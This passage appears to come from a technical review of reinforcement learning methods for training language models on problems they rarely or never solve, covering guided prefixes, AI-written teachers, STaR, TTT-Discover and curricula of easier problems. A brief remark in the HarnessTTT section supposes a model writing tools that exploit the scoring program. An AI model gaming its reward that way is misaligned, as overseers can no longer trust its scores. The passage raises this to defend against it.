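The correction multiplies the advantage at each token by the ratio of the token's probability under the original prompt to its probability under the guided one. This removes most of the credit from solutions copied from a large hint, but little from those the model could have found alone. If p is the success rate without guidance and q is the rate with it, the correction multiplies the credit for whole successful responses by p/q on average, and the penalty for failures by (1 − p)/(1 − q). With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct,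 average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks was 3.9 percentage points higher than with GRPO, and the smaller models also improved.

On a problem with p = 0.1% and q = 40%, however, a guided success keeps only 0.25% of its credit. Agrawal and colleagues point out that the failures still produce an update when p is close to zero. But the average over failures, g_f, satisfies p · g_s + (1 − p) · g_f = 0, as an earlier section showed, and substituting this into their formula gives

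p(1 − q) · g_s − (1 − p)q · g_f = p · g_s

This is the average update of ordinary reinforcement learning, and it vanishes when p is zero. An exact correction therefore removes the bias that lets guidance start training when p is zero. The version used in practice works token by token and limits the ratio, so it doesn't follow this average exactly. Its task was also easier than the name "hard problems" suggests, because the unguided success rate was already 9.1% on the hard problems that Agrawal and colleagues used to illustrate the effect of prefixes. For a problem that the policy never solves, the trainer has to accept the mismatch and rely on the skill carrying over.

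### When an AI writes the solution

POPE's solutions came from people or other oracles, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. People can solve the problems it used, so POPE by itself doesn't show how to start without human help. If an AI system writes the solution, the procedure stays the same, but someone has to run the search for it, and perhaps nobody has read it.

Setlur and colleagues tested this with a method called PrefixRL. They sampled a Llama model with eight billion parameters on problems it rarely solved even once in 512 attempts, until they had one correct solution to each. They then trained the same model on the original problems and on copies that began with prefixes of those solutions. The model's accuracy typically stayed near zero as the prefix grew, then jumped once the prefix included a key idea, such as the name of a useful lemma. PrefixRL needed half as much computation,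 including the initial sampling, to reach the same training reward as a model that imitated the solutions before reinforcement learning. Its final accuracy on the original training problems was more than three times as high.

Prefixes from a Qwen model gave similar gains, so the solutions can come from a different model family than the policy's. In controlled experiments, the policy also learned to abandon a poor strategy in its prefix rather than just copying it, and needed less compute than standard reinforcement learning.

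Setlur and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, adding the prefixed problems doesn't change which policy is best on the original ones. One assumption is that every prefix comes from a correct solution that some policy of the same kind could produce reliably. They also prove that the number of updates in their bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts the search needed. A problem that took a million attempts to solve would need about twice as many updates as one that took a thousand, though the search would still take a thousand times as much computation.

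AI-written guidance may also contain bad reasoning. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) tests flawed guidance in a simulation where each hard problem contains four difficult decisions of eight types. The guidance was always wrong for three of the types. Plain GRPO reached 99.1% on easy problems and 0.0% on hard ones. The guided method reached 99.5% on the hard ones without hints at test time. It accepted an average of only 7.4 guided responses per run. This was enough because the same decisions recur in many problems, so learning one helps with every problem that contains it. Real problems share steps much less neatly, and we can't tell from the simulation how many guided responses they would need.

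Guidance can also reveal too much. *Hide to Guide* (2026) blanks out final answers and crucial intermediate results in expert solutions, leaving a fill-in-the-blank outline of the procedure. On mathematics, programming and search tasks, this worked better than both plain GRPO and showing the full solution. Deng similarly found that a model given a correct draft in its prompt learned to copy.

### A robot teacher with access to the simulator

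The clearest case of AI-made examples making it possible to learn tasks with no observed successes comes from robotics. *SynthDemo-RL* (Kingetsu, Kurihara and colleagues, 2026) used a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. People had recorded demonstrations of some simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, but not of altered versions in which the objects were moved or the goals changed. On 27 of 57 altered tasks, the model failed all 50 test attempts.

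The teacher is a program that reads the objects' exact positions from the simulator. One neural network proposes ways to grip the object, and a script moves the arm through a series of points. After a failure, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reviews the log and images of the attempt, then revises the plan, for example by changing the depth of the grip. The program never succeeded on 12 of the 57 tasks without these revisions, but it succeeded at least once on every task with them. Kingetsu and colleagues kept 50 successful attempts per task, trained the model to imitate them, and then trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded only success.

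| Policy | Average success, objects moved | Average success, goals changed | Tasks with at least one success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training on the new tasks | 30.0% | 29.7% | 30 of 57 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 41.9% | 68.4% | 37 of 57 |
| Teacher program | 65.6% | 71.0% | 57 of 57 |
| Imitation of the teacher | 56.2% | 54.1% | 57 of 57 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 97.8% | 97.1% | 57 of 57 |

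Reinforcement learning alone raised the success rate above zero on 10 of the 27 tasks and left the other 17 at zero, although it used as much practice as the reinforcement learning that followed imitation. It also reduced the success rate to zero on three tasks that the model could sometimes do. A low success rate after imitation had little effect on the final rate. Among the tasks with moved objects, those that started below 50% ended at 97.0% on average, and those that started higher ended at 98.4%. Kingetsu and colleagues conclude that a teacher should aim for one success on every task and leave reliability to reinforcement learning.

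This supports the idea of a seed better than most of the language-model experiments do, because the final policy far surpassed its teacher. But a person could easily have steered the arm through any of the tasks. The result shows that an AI system can replace a human demonstrator, and only suggests that it can help when no human can demonstrate the task. Zero successes in 50 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of almost 6%, which may be why ordinary training worked on some of the tasks.

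Imitating the synthetic examples gave an average success rate of 56.7% on the unaltered tasks, compared with 97.7% for the same number of human demonstrations. Reinforcement learning then raised the 56.7% to 96.0%, but it did not remove the teacher's jerky style. On one group of tasks, the arm moved at or near its maximum command in about 16% of the teacher's steps, 13% of the final policy's and 3% of a human operator's. The reward checked only whether the task succeeded, so the policy was not rewarded for moving more smoothly.

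The method also depends on a simulator. Kingetsu and colleagues trained a policy entirely in simulation, and it failed when they let it control a real arm using the arm's cameras. The arm succeeded in all 20 trials of each of four tasks when it replayed movements the policy had planned in the simulator, but people had placed the objects exactly where they were in the simulator.

### A teacher that has only a description

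A teacher can work without a simulator's hidden information if someone describes the task well. *The Blindfolded Controller* (Khan, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) used a *decision model*, a pretrained model that takes a description of a situation and a list of options, then assigns each option a probability. The model had no training on the tasks and no access to the reward. At each step, it read a text description of the current state and chose an action. A small network learned to imitate these choices, then improved through reinforcement learning.

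In a simulated Moon landing, the decision model succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts. A network that imitated one of its landings and then trained with reinforcement learning succeeded in all 20 test episodes. The better of two versions of the method beat reinforcement learning from scratch on all seven tasks and beat the decision model on five.

The decision model stayed ahead of the trained networks on the two tasks that required finding a way through several rooms. On the smaller task, it scored 0.76, the trained networks scored 0.68 and 0.73, and reinforcement learning from scratch scored 0. The networks' scores hardly rose during reinforcement learning. One possible reason is that the decision model's prompt included recent steps, while the networks received only the current view and had no record of where they had been. If so, more practice would not have made up for the missing information.

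The descriptions contained a good deal of human knowledge. They could include a strategy hint of one or two sentences, and they had to explain accurately what each action did. In a task of driving a car up a steep hill, when the decision model had only the actions' names, it always pushed right and never reached the flag. This approach therefore suits tasks that people understand but can't perform, such as those that require faster reactions than people have. It helps much less when nobody can describe a good strategy.

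### Searching for tasks and solutions together

Ping, Yang and colleagues (2026) built GRADUS, which writes both tasks and example solutions for language-model agents. The agents handle requests in simulated airline, shop, telephone and in-car systems, each with its own rules. One model, the proposer, lists what each action requires and causes, then combines actions into increasingly difficult tasks and writes a reference solution for each. The same model also plays a customer service agent that tries to solve the task without seeing the reference, making several attempts in parallel and receiving feedback after failures. A program replays the reference and the attempt from the same starting state, and accepts the example only if the outcomes match and the rules were followed.

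If they don't match, the system calls the model again to decide whether to revise the task or keep looking for a solution. Retrying matters because a system that discards every task it fails on the first attempt collects mostly easy ones. Medium and hard tasks made up 41% of those accepted in the first round, 75% of those recovered in the second and 83% of those recovered in the third. On the telephone tasks, a student trained without the checks and retries scored 65%, while one trained on the full set scored 75%.

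The most striking result came from the in-car tasks that test whether an agent admits what it can't do. The proposer, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded 64% of the time with a single attempt, 72% with four attempts, and 88% with feedback and retries. The student, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, started at 45%. Imitating the proposer's successes raised it to 74%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 91% in a single attempt, slightly above the proposer's rate with feedback and retries. The student could outperform the proposer because the reward came from the replay check and not from the proposer's opinion.

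It is one result, however, and the margin is three points. In Ping and colleagues' other comparison, on airline tasks with an open-weight proposer, the student reached 69% through imitation, far below the proposer's 88% with search. They report no reinforcement learning for that comparison. None of the students started near zero. The replay check also lets some mistakes through. When two people audited difficult test tasks made by the same process, they judged 87.5% of the airline tasks and 90.5% of the in-car tasks correct. Such an audit is possible because people understand airline rules. For tasks that people don't understand, a similar share of faulty examples could easily go unnoticed.

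### Solved examples of other problems

The guidance can also come from solutions to other problems. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) starts by putting two solved examples of the same kind of task before half of the training prompts. It steadily reduces this share to zero, so by the end the policy has to solve the tasks without examples. For a set of puzzles, a program computed the answers in the examples and GPT-5.2 wrote the reasoning.

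With GRPO, the method beat ordinary training on all ten combinations of puzzle and model, with gains of 1.3 to 22.3 percentage points. In Q, an unusual programming language, the success rate rose from 5.0% to 26.3%. With another training algorithm, results improved on three puzzles but got worse on two, in one case falling from 8.7% to 1.7%. Agashe and colleagues think the examples may have been a poor fit for those two puzzles. The method needs solutions only to problems similar to the one the model is trying to solve.

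### When no system ever succeeds

Every method that uses verified examples becomes circular if no available system ever succeeds at the task. The verifier rejects every output, however many attempts, tools and corrections the system gets, so there are no examples to use. Extra help narrows the range of tasks that provide no training signal, but does not eliminate it.

In situation (b), where nobody knows the answer, a verified example means that the system has already solved the problem. Training on it is worthwhile only if it helps with other problems or makes similar solutions easier to find. The trainer therefore needs the system to solve some problems of a kind and learn skills that carry over to the rest. In situation (c), no verifier can discard the failures, and a faulty judge could fill the collection with wrong examples.

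When no attempt has succeeded, a trainer can still guide the policy with unverified material, such as a plausible plan or the opening of a failed attempt. The verifier then checks only what the policy produces with that guidance. A doubtful example is safer as guidance than as a training target, because bad guidance wastes rollouts but earns no reward, while training on a bad example directly teaches the policy its mistakes. However, the policy can't learn anything from the guidance until at least one guided rollout succeeds.

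## Building on the model's own attempts

Reinforcement learning can also start from the model's own attempts when some of them succeed or get partway to a solution. The best-known evidence that a system can reach superhuman ability this way comes from the board game Go.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's first AlphaGo began with human demonstrations. A network learned to predict the moves in millions of positions from strong players' games, then improved by playing against versions of itself. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, used no human games. It began with the rules and random play. Before each move it searched through possible continuations, and its network learned to choose the moves that the search selected and to predict the winner. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself,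 it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

Self-play in Go gave AlphaGo Zero two advantages that most language tasks lack. The rules determine the winner of every game, so the reward is never wrong. The opponent is also exactly as strong as the player, so even a beginner wins about half its games. Eight games between equal players all go the same way less than 1% of the time, so there are nearly always both wins and losses to learn from. If AlphaGo Zero had started by playing Lee, it would have lost every game and had no wins to reinforce.

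A proof checker can judge a proof as reliably as the rules of Go decide a game, but theorem proving has no opponent that matches the model's strength, so a weak model may face theorems far too hard for it. The closest substitute is to have the model write problems at its own level, which a later section covers.

### Keeping the successes and retraining

When the set of problems is fixed, the simplest approach is to sample attempts, keep the ones that succeed, and train on them. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied this to GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, in *STaR*. They put about ten worked examples in the prompt to show the model how to reason, had it answer thousands of questions, and discarded every response with a wrong final answer. They fine-tuned the original model on the remaining responses, used the improved model to answer the questions again, and repeated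 this until performance stopped rising.

GPT-J's accuracy started below 1% on adding two-digit numbers and close to zero on longer ones. After 16 rounds of the full method, including a step described below, it correctly answered 89.5% of sums with up to five digits. A version trained on 10,000 sums to give answers without reasoning reached 76.3%. On a set of common-sense questions, GPT-J trained with the method scored 72.5%, almost the same as a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

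Zelikman and colleagues point out that this loop approximates a policy-gradient update:

Σ 1(answer correct) · ∇ log π_θ(reasoning, answer | question)

The factor 1(answer correct) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so a problem that the model never solves has no effect on training. Training on the solved problems may make some of the others solvable, but only if the model solves some at the start, and the loop stalls once the model stops solving new ones. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, couldn't start the loop even on arithmetic.

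The filter also checks only final answers. Each common-sense question has five options, so worthless reasoning passes about one time in five.

### Using an answer that people already know

To get past the stall, Zelikman and colleagues give the model the right answer and ask it to reason towards it, which they call *rationalization*. For example, one question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. The model is told that the answer is a grocery cart, so it only has to write an argument that ends there. The researchers then remove the answer from the prompt and train the model as if it had found the reasoning alone. This made accuracy on arithmetic rise especially quickly. As with other examples written from a known answer, the reasoning may justify the answer in a way that nobody could have used to find it.

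Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning*, turn such explanations into hints. Their method, NuRL, has the model explain why the known answer is correct, then reduce the explanation to the main idea needed, without revealing the answer or the steps. The trainer runs ordinary GRPO until it stops improving the model. After that, whenever all eight rollouts on a problem fail, the trainer samples eight more, seven with the hint and one without. Leaving the hint out of one rollout makes it less likely that all eight succeed, which would again produce no update.

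The gains over GRPO were modest. Average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 35.9% to 37.5% for a small Llama model and from 79.3% to 80.1% for a small Qwen model. Hints from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, raised these figures to 39.3% and 80.7%. GRPO used 16 rollouts per problem throughout, so extra sampling doesn't explain the difference.

Chen and colleagues also report that NuRL raised pass@1024 on GPQA to 69.7%, compared with 63.6% for GRPO, and take this as a sign that the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before. But GPQA is multiple choice, so 1,024 random guesses would almost always include the right answer. A score of 63.6% therefore shows that the GRPO-trained model keeps repeating the same wrong answers, and NuRL's higher score may only mean that its answers are more varied. On MATH-500, where guessing doesn't work, pass@1024 was already 96.4% before training,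 and neither method raised it.

Hints helped less when they revealed more. Abstract hints worked best, followed by the first quarter of a solution, then a full explanation. Giving the model the answer did the most harm, because it learned to copy the answer instead of reasoning. Hints also worked better when the model got them only after complete failures. On MATH-500, the Llama model scored 58.0% this way and 53.1% when it got hints on every problem, compared with 56.9% for GRPO.

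A failed attempt may also need only a small repair. Guo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LatentRevise*, keep the first 80% of a failed response and look for a small change to it that would lead to the right answer. They don't edit the words directly. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and these can be adjusted gradually while the model itself stays fixed. The method adjusts them to reduce

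log P(failed ending) − α log P(right answer) − β log P(original opening)

The first term steers the model away from the ending that failed, the second steers it towards the known answer, and the third keeps the opening close to ordinary language. The weights α and β set the relative importance of these terms. The model writes a new ending from the adjusted opening, and a verifier checks the answer. If the answer is right, the method replaces each adjusted embedding with a matching real token, and the result becomes a training example.

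Without a further restriction, the adjustment could hide the answer in the numbers, so Guo and colleagues allow only weighted averages of real tokens' embeddings. This makes the answer harder to hide but doesn't guarantee that the new reasoning is sound.

Two Qwen models each trained on the problems they had failed in all 32 attempts. These problems made up 47% of the training set for the smaller model and 26% for the larger. The table gives average results on four mathematics benchmarks.

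| Training on the unsolved problems | 1.5B, pass@1 | 1.5B, pass@32 | 8B, pass@1 | 8B, pass@32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.1% | 46.7% | 18.2% | 64.4% |
| GRPO, 8 rollouts | 14.7% | 44.8% | 19.4% | 62.8% |
| GRPO, 16 rollouts | 17.7% | 50.7% | 21.0% | 58.9% |
| GRPO, 8 rollouts, with LatentRevise | 18.1% | 53.5% | 22.6% | 65.1% |

LatentRevise did best in every column, but for the smaller model, doubling the number of rollouts gave most of the gain in pass@1. As in the POPE experiments, many of the problems were probably hard for the models but not impossible. Another method in the comparison used a copy of the model that had seen the answer to guide the model token by token. Both models did worse after that training than before it, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that answers make poor hints.

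Rationalization, NuRL and LatentRevise all need the answer before the model has found it, so they work only in situation (a). When nobody knows the answer, the model needs another way to tell which of its failed attempts are worth building on.

### Training on one unsolved problem

A graded score can show a model how good each of its attempts is. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) train a model on the single problem they want to solve, such as finding the fastest program for a job. Their method, TTT-Discover, has to find only one excellent solution, so the model can do badly on average and forget how to do everything else.

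The method keeps a buffer of past solutions and their scores. At each step it picks eight solutions from the buffer, and the model makes 64 attempts to improve on each. The method adds the best results to the buffer and uses all 512 attempts for a single update of the model. A run lasts 50 steps, so a solution can accumulate dozens of improvements, too many to fit into one attempt. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and put the cost of a run at about $500.

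To choose where to restart, the method gives each solution s in the buffer the score

Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

Q(s) is the best reward that any attempt starting from s has achieved, or the reward of s itself if there have been none. P(s) is larger for solutions that rank higher in the buffer. T is the total number of restarts so far, n(s) counts the restarts from s and its descendants, and c sets the amount of exploration. After nine restarts from a solution or its descendants, the second term is a tenth of what it would be with none, so the search gradually turns to solutions it has tried less often. AlphaGo Zero used a similar rule to choose which moves to explore, but it averaged the results from each move, while TTT-Discover uses the best result because one good descendant is enough.

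The training objective also favours the best result. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, whereas TTT-Discover maximises log E[e^(βR)], where R is the reward. Each attempt then gets a weight, and its advantage is that weight minus 1:

w_i = e^(βR_i) / mean(e^(βR_1), …, e^(βR_G))

When β is close to zero, the advantages are proportional to the ordinary ones. As β grows, more of the weight goes to the best attempt. The method chooses β separately for each group, so that the weights are about as concentrated as if half the attempts shared all the weight equally. For a group of four attempts with rewards of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, β is about 13.4.

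| Reward | Ordinary advantage | Exponential weight | Advantage in TTT-Discover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −0.30 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.00 | 0.21 | −0.79 |
| 0.9 | +0.10 | 0.79 | −0.21 |
| 1.0 | +0.20 | 3.00 | +2.00 |

TTT-Discover makes the attempt that scored 0.9 less likely, whereas ordinary training would reinforce it half as strongly as the best attempt. In practice, TTT-Discover leaves each attempt out of the mean used to calculate that attempt's advantage, which raises the best attempt's advantage in this example from 2 to about 8. It also applies a small penalty for drifting from the original model.

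### What the training found

One test was a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1955. The task is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size, A and B. For each k, we count the pairs with a in A, b in B and a − b = k, and the aim is to make the largest of these counts as small as possible. For large n, the best achievable count is a constant times n, but nobody knows the constant. Any suitable function gives an upper limit on it, which a short calculation can confirm. The other main test was TriMul, a competition to write the fastest code for a matrix operation used in AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. The table compares TTT-Discover with 25,600 independent attempts by the same model without training. Lower is better in every row.

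| Problem | Best human result | 25,600 independent attempts | TTT-Discover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdős, upper limit | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| TriMul on an H100 chip | 1,371 µs | 5,390 µs | 1,161 µs |
| TriMul on an A100 chip | 4,531 µs | 9,220 µs | 2,198 µs |

On the Erdős problem, independent sampling beat both the human record and the 0.380924 found by AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that searches for better programs with a fixed model. It improved on the human record by about 40% as much as TTT-Discover did. On TriMul, independent sampling fell far short of the best human code, which TTT-Discover clearly beat. TTT-Discover's result on the A100 is striking because its code was timed only on H100 chips during training.

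TTT-Discover fell slightly short of AlphaEvolve on another mathematical problem, and its code for a second competition was not measurably faster than the best human entry.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered for TriMul:

| Training | Starting point of each attempt | Best runtime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | From scratch | 5,352 µs |
| Exponential weights | From scratch | 5,274 µs |
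| None | Past solutions | 2,061 µs |
| Average reward | Past solutions | 1,986 µs |
| Exponential weights | Past solutions | 1,203 µs |

Reusing solutions made the largest difference, and training without reuse achieved almost nothing. Training for the average reward improved little on reuse alone. Training led to code faster than the best human entry only when it used the exponential weights. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

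The method avoids the zero-signal region because poor solutions to these problems are easy to find. The Erdős runs began with random functions that satisfied the rules, and the TriMul runs began with slow code. A group of attempts with equal scores would still produce no useful update, as in GRPO. A proof checker gives a nearly complete proof the same zero as a hopeless one, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that the method doesn't yet work with such pass-or-fail rewards.

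People can check how well a result scores without understanding how the model found it, but this check covers only what the score measures. The organisers of the TriMul competition confirmed that the code met their rules, but noted that its use of lower-precision numbers might cause errors in larger programs. A biologist who reviewed a winning program for cleaning up gene-activity data warned that a better benchmark score may not lead to better biology.

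### Whether the model's weights need to change

If reuse provides most of the benefit, the model might not need training. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps TTT-Discover's buffer and restart rule but replaces the training with written notes. Every few steps, the model reviews its attempts and records practical lessons, such as how to avoid a common error, and ideas that improved a score. It sees these notes in its prompts for later attempts, and its weights never change.

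This method, Test-Time Memory Evolution (TTME), matched or beat the published training results on all five mathematical problems. With gpt-oss-120b, it lowered the Erdős limit to 0.380862, compared with 0.380876 for training. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, it used about 83% to 85% less computation than training, even counting the calls that maintained the notes. Combining TTME with training gave worse results than TTME alone on the two problems where Liu and colleagues tried it.

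Notes use much less computation than training, but the evidence that they find better solutions is weak. Liu and colleagues took the training scores from the original papers instead of rerunning the training, and some of the margins are tiny. With Qwen3-8B, the Erdős scores were 0.380927 for notes and 0.380932 for training. When a different team ran TTT-Discover three times with Qwen3-8B, the average was 0.380995, so scores can vary between runs or set-ups by much more than the gap between the methods. Liu and colleagues also tested only mathematical constructions. On one of these, Qwen3-8B did as well with the buffer alone as with training, so training had little to add. They didn't test TriMul, where training made a clear difference.

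Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026), who reran TTT-Discover, think its exponential weights may lead the model to abandon a promising idea because the first version scores badly. Their method, *CURIO*, therefore adds a reward for surprise. A small network learns to predict how the model's internal state will change with each token. When the model picks a token other than its first choice, CURIO adjusts that token's advantage according to the size of the prediction error, and larger errors earn a bonus.

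Averaged over three runs, CURIO beat TTT-Discover on five of six mathematical problems at each of three model sizes and tied on the sixth. Most of the gains were small. The largest was in the search for a matrix with the largest possible determinant, where the 235-billion-parameter model scored 0.928 with CURIO and 0.785 with TTT-Discover. For most of the problems, Feng and colleagues chose the strength of the bonus by testing several values on those same problems, so the results are probably somewhat better than they would be on a new one. They caution that a surprising step isn't necessarily a new idea. Before applying the bonus, CURIO discards groups in which every attempt scores the same, so the bonus doesn't help when all attempts fail.

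*HarnessTTT* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write *harnesses*, which are the instructions, tools and limits that control how a model works on a task. A second model, whose weights stay fixed, uses each harness to search for solutions. The score of the best solution becomes the reward for the model that wrote the harness.

With 320 rollouts per method, training the harness writer gave better final results on both test problems than training the solver or improving harnesses through the prompt alone. But 320 rollouts is about 1% of TTT-Discover's budget, so the comparison favours methods that improve quickly and doesn't show which would do best in a full run. HarnessTTT, using 27-billion-parameter models, produced TriMul code that Ma and colleagues timed at 1,096 µs. They timed TTT-Discover's code at 1,291 µs on the same chip.

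A learned harness can also be used with another model. Ma and colleagues continued the search using their harness with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and matched or beat the best reported results on nine of 14 problems. GPT-5.5 is much stronger than the original solver, so the harness accounts for only part of this result.

Notes and harnesses are easier to oversee than updates to a model's weights because people can read them. A reviewer can see which idea the search is relying on, delete a bad instruction, or notice a tool that exploits the scoring program. Readability doesn't prevent reward hacking, however, so HarnessTTT still has to test the tools that the model writes and keep them from accessing the scoring program's code.

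### Learning to revise

TTT-Discover trains a model for one problem and keeps the solution. Exploratory Iteration (ExIt) uses a similar buffer to train a model that is better at revising its work on problems it hasn't seen. Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach (2026), in *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement*, save partial histories of attempts and turn each one into a new task, which is to improve the latest attempt once. The reward is

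max(0, Δ/Δ_max)

where Δ is the improvement and Δ_max is the largest improvement still possible. The result of each revision can become the start of another task, so the training problems grow out of the model's own work.

ExIt selects the histories that seem most useful for learning. It trains only single revisions, but the resulting models could keep improving their answers over more rounds than they had typically seen in training. Jiang and colleagues found this in competition mathematics, tool use and machine-learning engineering, in some cases after starting from a single problem. As with TTT-Discover, the reward has to reflect partial progress, because every revision scores zero on a pass-or-fail task that the model never solves.

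## Easier problems, including ones the model writes

When the reward is pass-or-fail and every attempt at a hard problem fails, a trainer can instead train the model on easier problems that use the same skills. Suppose the hard problem requires the model to use one skill correctly four times, and each use succeeds 5% of the time. The model solves the problem about six times in a million (0.05^4), so training on it directly would almost certainly fail. But an easier problem that needs the skill only once has a 5% success rate, which is enough for reinforcement learning. If practice on such problems raises the success rate for each use to 60%, the success rate on the hard problem rises to 13%, even though the model never solved it during training.

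This calculation assumes that the easier problem exercises the skill in a form that carries over. Experiments differ on how often that happens.

### A graph task that starts at zero

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, used a path-finding task whose difficulty they could control. The task uses star graphs, which have a central point with several branches, each a chain of points. The model gets a list of which points are connected and has to write out the path from the centre to the end of a particular branch. A short program could have produced any number of demonstrations, but Prakash and Buvanesh left them out to see what else could get training started.

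On graphs with ten branches of ten points, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never earned a reward in ordinary training. Choosing a branch at random and following it without a mistake would succeed one time in ten, so the model evidently couldn't even follow a branch reliably.

They tried four training methods. The first was GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. The second, VinePPO, splits each rollout into steps and gives each step its own advantage:

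A(step) = V(after the step) − V(before the step)

V is the share of the model's continuations from that point that succeed. Prakash and Buvanesh estimated it from three continuations. The third method, Progress Rewards, adds a similar term to the ordinary advantage, but a different model, the *prover*, writes the continuations. The fourth, best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, trains the model to produce at least one correct answer in N attempts, which should encourage variety.

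All four methods stayed at zero, even though VinePPO and Progress Rewards ran about five times as long as the others. Prakash and Buvanesh had to write their own code for several of the methods, but a simple programming error is unlikely to explain the result, because all four methods worked on graphs with three branches of three points, where the model started at about 20%.

Researchers call step-by-step rewards dense because every step can earn one. Here the rewards were zero, because each one is the difference in V before and after a step, and V is zero at both points if no continuation ever succeeds. Clay and colleagues based partial credit on a known solution, so a failed attempt could still earn some, whereas VinePPO can only base credit on final successes.

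A better prover didn't help either. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two provers that solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs, and these gave non-zero step advantages about 50% and 60% of the time. The model still solved nothing, and its responses often broke down into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers behaved too differently from the model, so a step that helped a prover didn't help the model. Best-of-N-aware training broke down similarly, because its penalties become very large when nearly every attempt fails.

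### The graphs that unlocked it

Prakash and Buvanesh then returned to the first method and changed only the training data, mixing easier graphs with the hard ones in equal parts.

| Easier graphs in the mixture | Result on the hard graphs | Behaviour the model learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five branches of five points | About 85% solved | Searching through the branches |
| Two branches of five points | No progress | Trying two branches, then answering |
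| Five branches of two points | No progress | Looking up the answer in the list |
| All three kinds | Solved | Searching through the branches |

A graph with two branches never requires the model to keep searching after two failures. If each branch has only two points, the destination is next to the centre, so the model never has to follow a chain or turn back. Training on either kind of graph rewards a strategy that fails on the hard task.

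One of the provers trained only on graphs with five branches of five points, yet solved about 65% of the hard graphs, so most of the skill carried over without practice on the target task.

Prakash and Buvanesh recommend mixing in problems of every available difficulty, since it is often hard to know in advance which ones will help. Their evidence comes from one small model and one artificial task, in which a single procedure solves every graph.

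### When easy problems get in the way

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found that adding easy problems to the training set left a model worse at hard competition mathematics than training on hard problems alone. They attribute this to the ray interference described earlier. Pass@32 on the hard problems rose faster at first but levelled off lower. Problems that the model initially solved about 60% of the time did more harm than those it solved about 30% of the time.

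The share of easy problems doesn't explain the disagreement, because both teams tested equal numbers of easy and hard problems. But a larger share of easy problems did more harm in Qu and colleagues' experiments.

Shared skill is a better explanation. The same search procedure solves every star graph, whereas Qu and colleagues chose their easy mathematics problems by success rate, without requiring that they use the same methods as the hard ones. *Ray Interference* (2019) attributes the effect partly to conflicting feedback on parameters that several tasks share, and feedback from unrelated problems can conflict more. This fits the slower learning that Qu and colleagues saw when they paired a hard problem with an unrelated easy one. It is less clear whether a related easy problem helps. Their main text reports slightly faster learning than with the hard problem alone, but a figure caption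 reports slower learning. They also measured relatedness by the similarity of the problems' text, which may be a poor guide to whether two problems need the same steps.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) also reports that, in programming, adding loosely related families of problems doesn't reliably help with hard ones. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested relatedness more directly by having a model simplify 1,012 hard programming problems into medium and easy versions. One easy version asks for the angle between two compass bearings, while the hard one asks for the smallest sector that contains all the bearings from each point on a map. Training on these chains of related problems led to higher solve rates on the medium and hard problems than training on unrelated problems of the same difficulty. Scores on outside benchmarks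 barely changed, so related problems seem to help mainly with the particular tasks they lead to.

The two results also differ in how much progress came from training on the hard problems alone. Qu and colleagues' model occasionally solved its hard problems, so training on them alone made progress, and adding easy problems interfered with it. On the graph task, training on the hard problems alone achieved nothing, so adding easy ones put no progress at risk. A trainer who sees occasional successes on the hard problems should therefore be more cautious about adding easy ones than a trainer who sees none.

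### Rewarding a teacher for its student's progress

If nobody knows which easier problems will help, a system can test them by training on them. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called SOAR, which starts with two copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. One copy, the teacher, writes mathematics problems with answers, and the other, the student, practises on them. The teacher has no access to the hard problems the student is meant to solve. Its prompt also contains no example problems, because the teacher often copied them in early trials.

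In each round, the teacher writes several sets of 64 problems. A student trains on each set for ten steps of reinforcement learning, with a reward for matching the teacher's answers. The trainer then tests the student on 64 real hard problems, and the reward for the set is

R(X) = accuracy after training on X − accuracy before

The trainer repeats this with four students for each set and averages the results. It then updates the teacher to make sets with larger gains more likely. If the average gain over three rounds exceeds one percentage point, one of the students trained on the best set becomes the new starting point. Otherwise, the student returns to its earlier state. The averaging matters because a gain of one point is less than one problem in 64.

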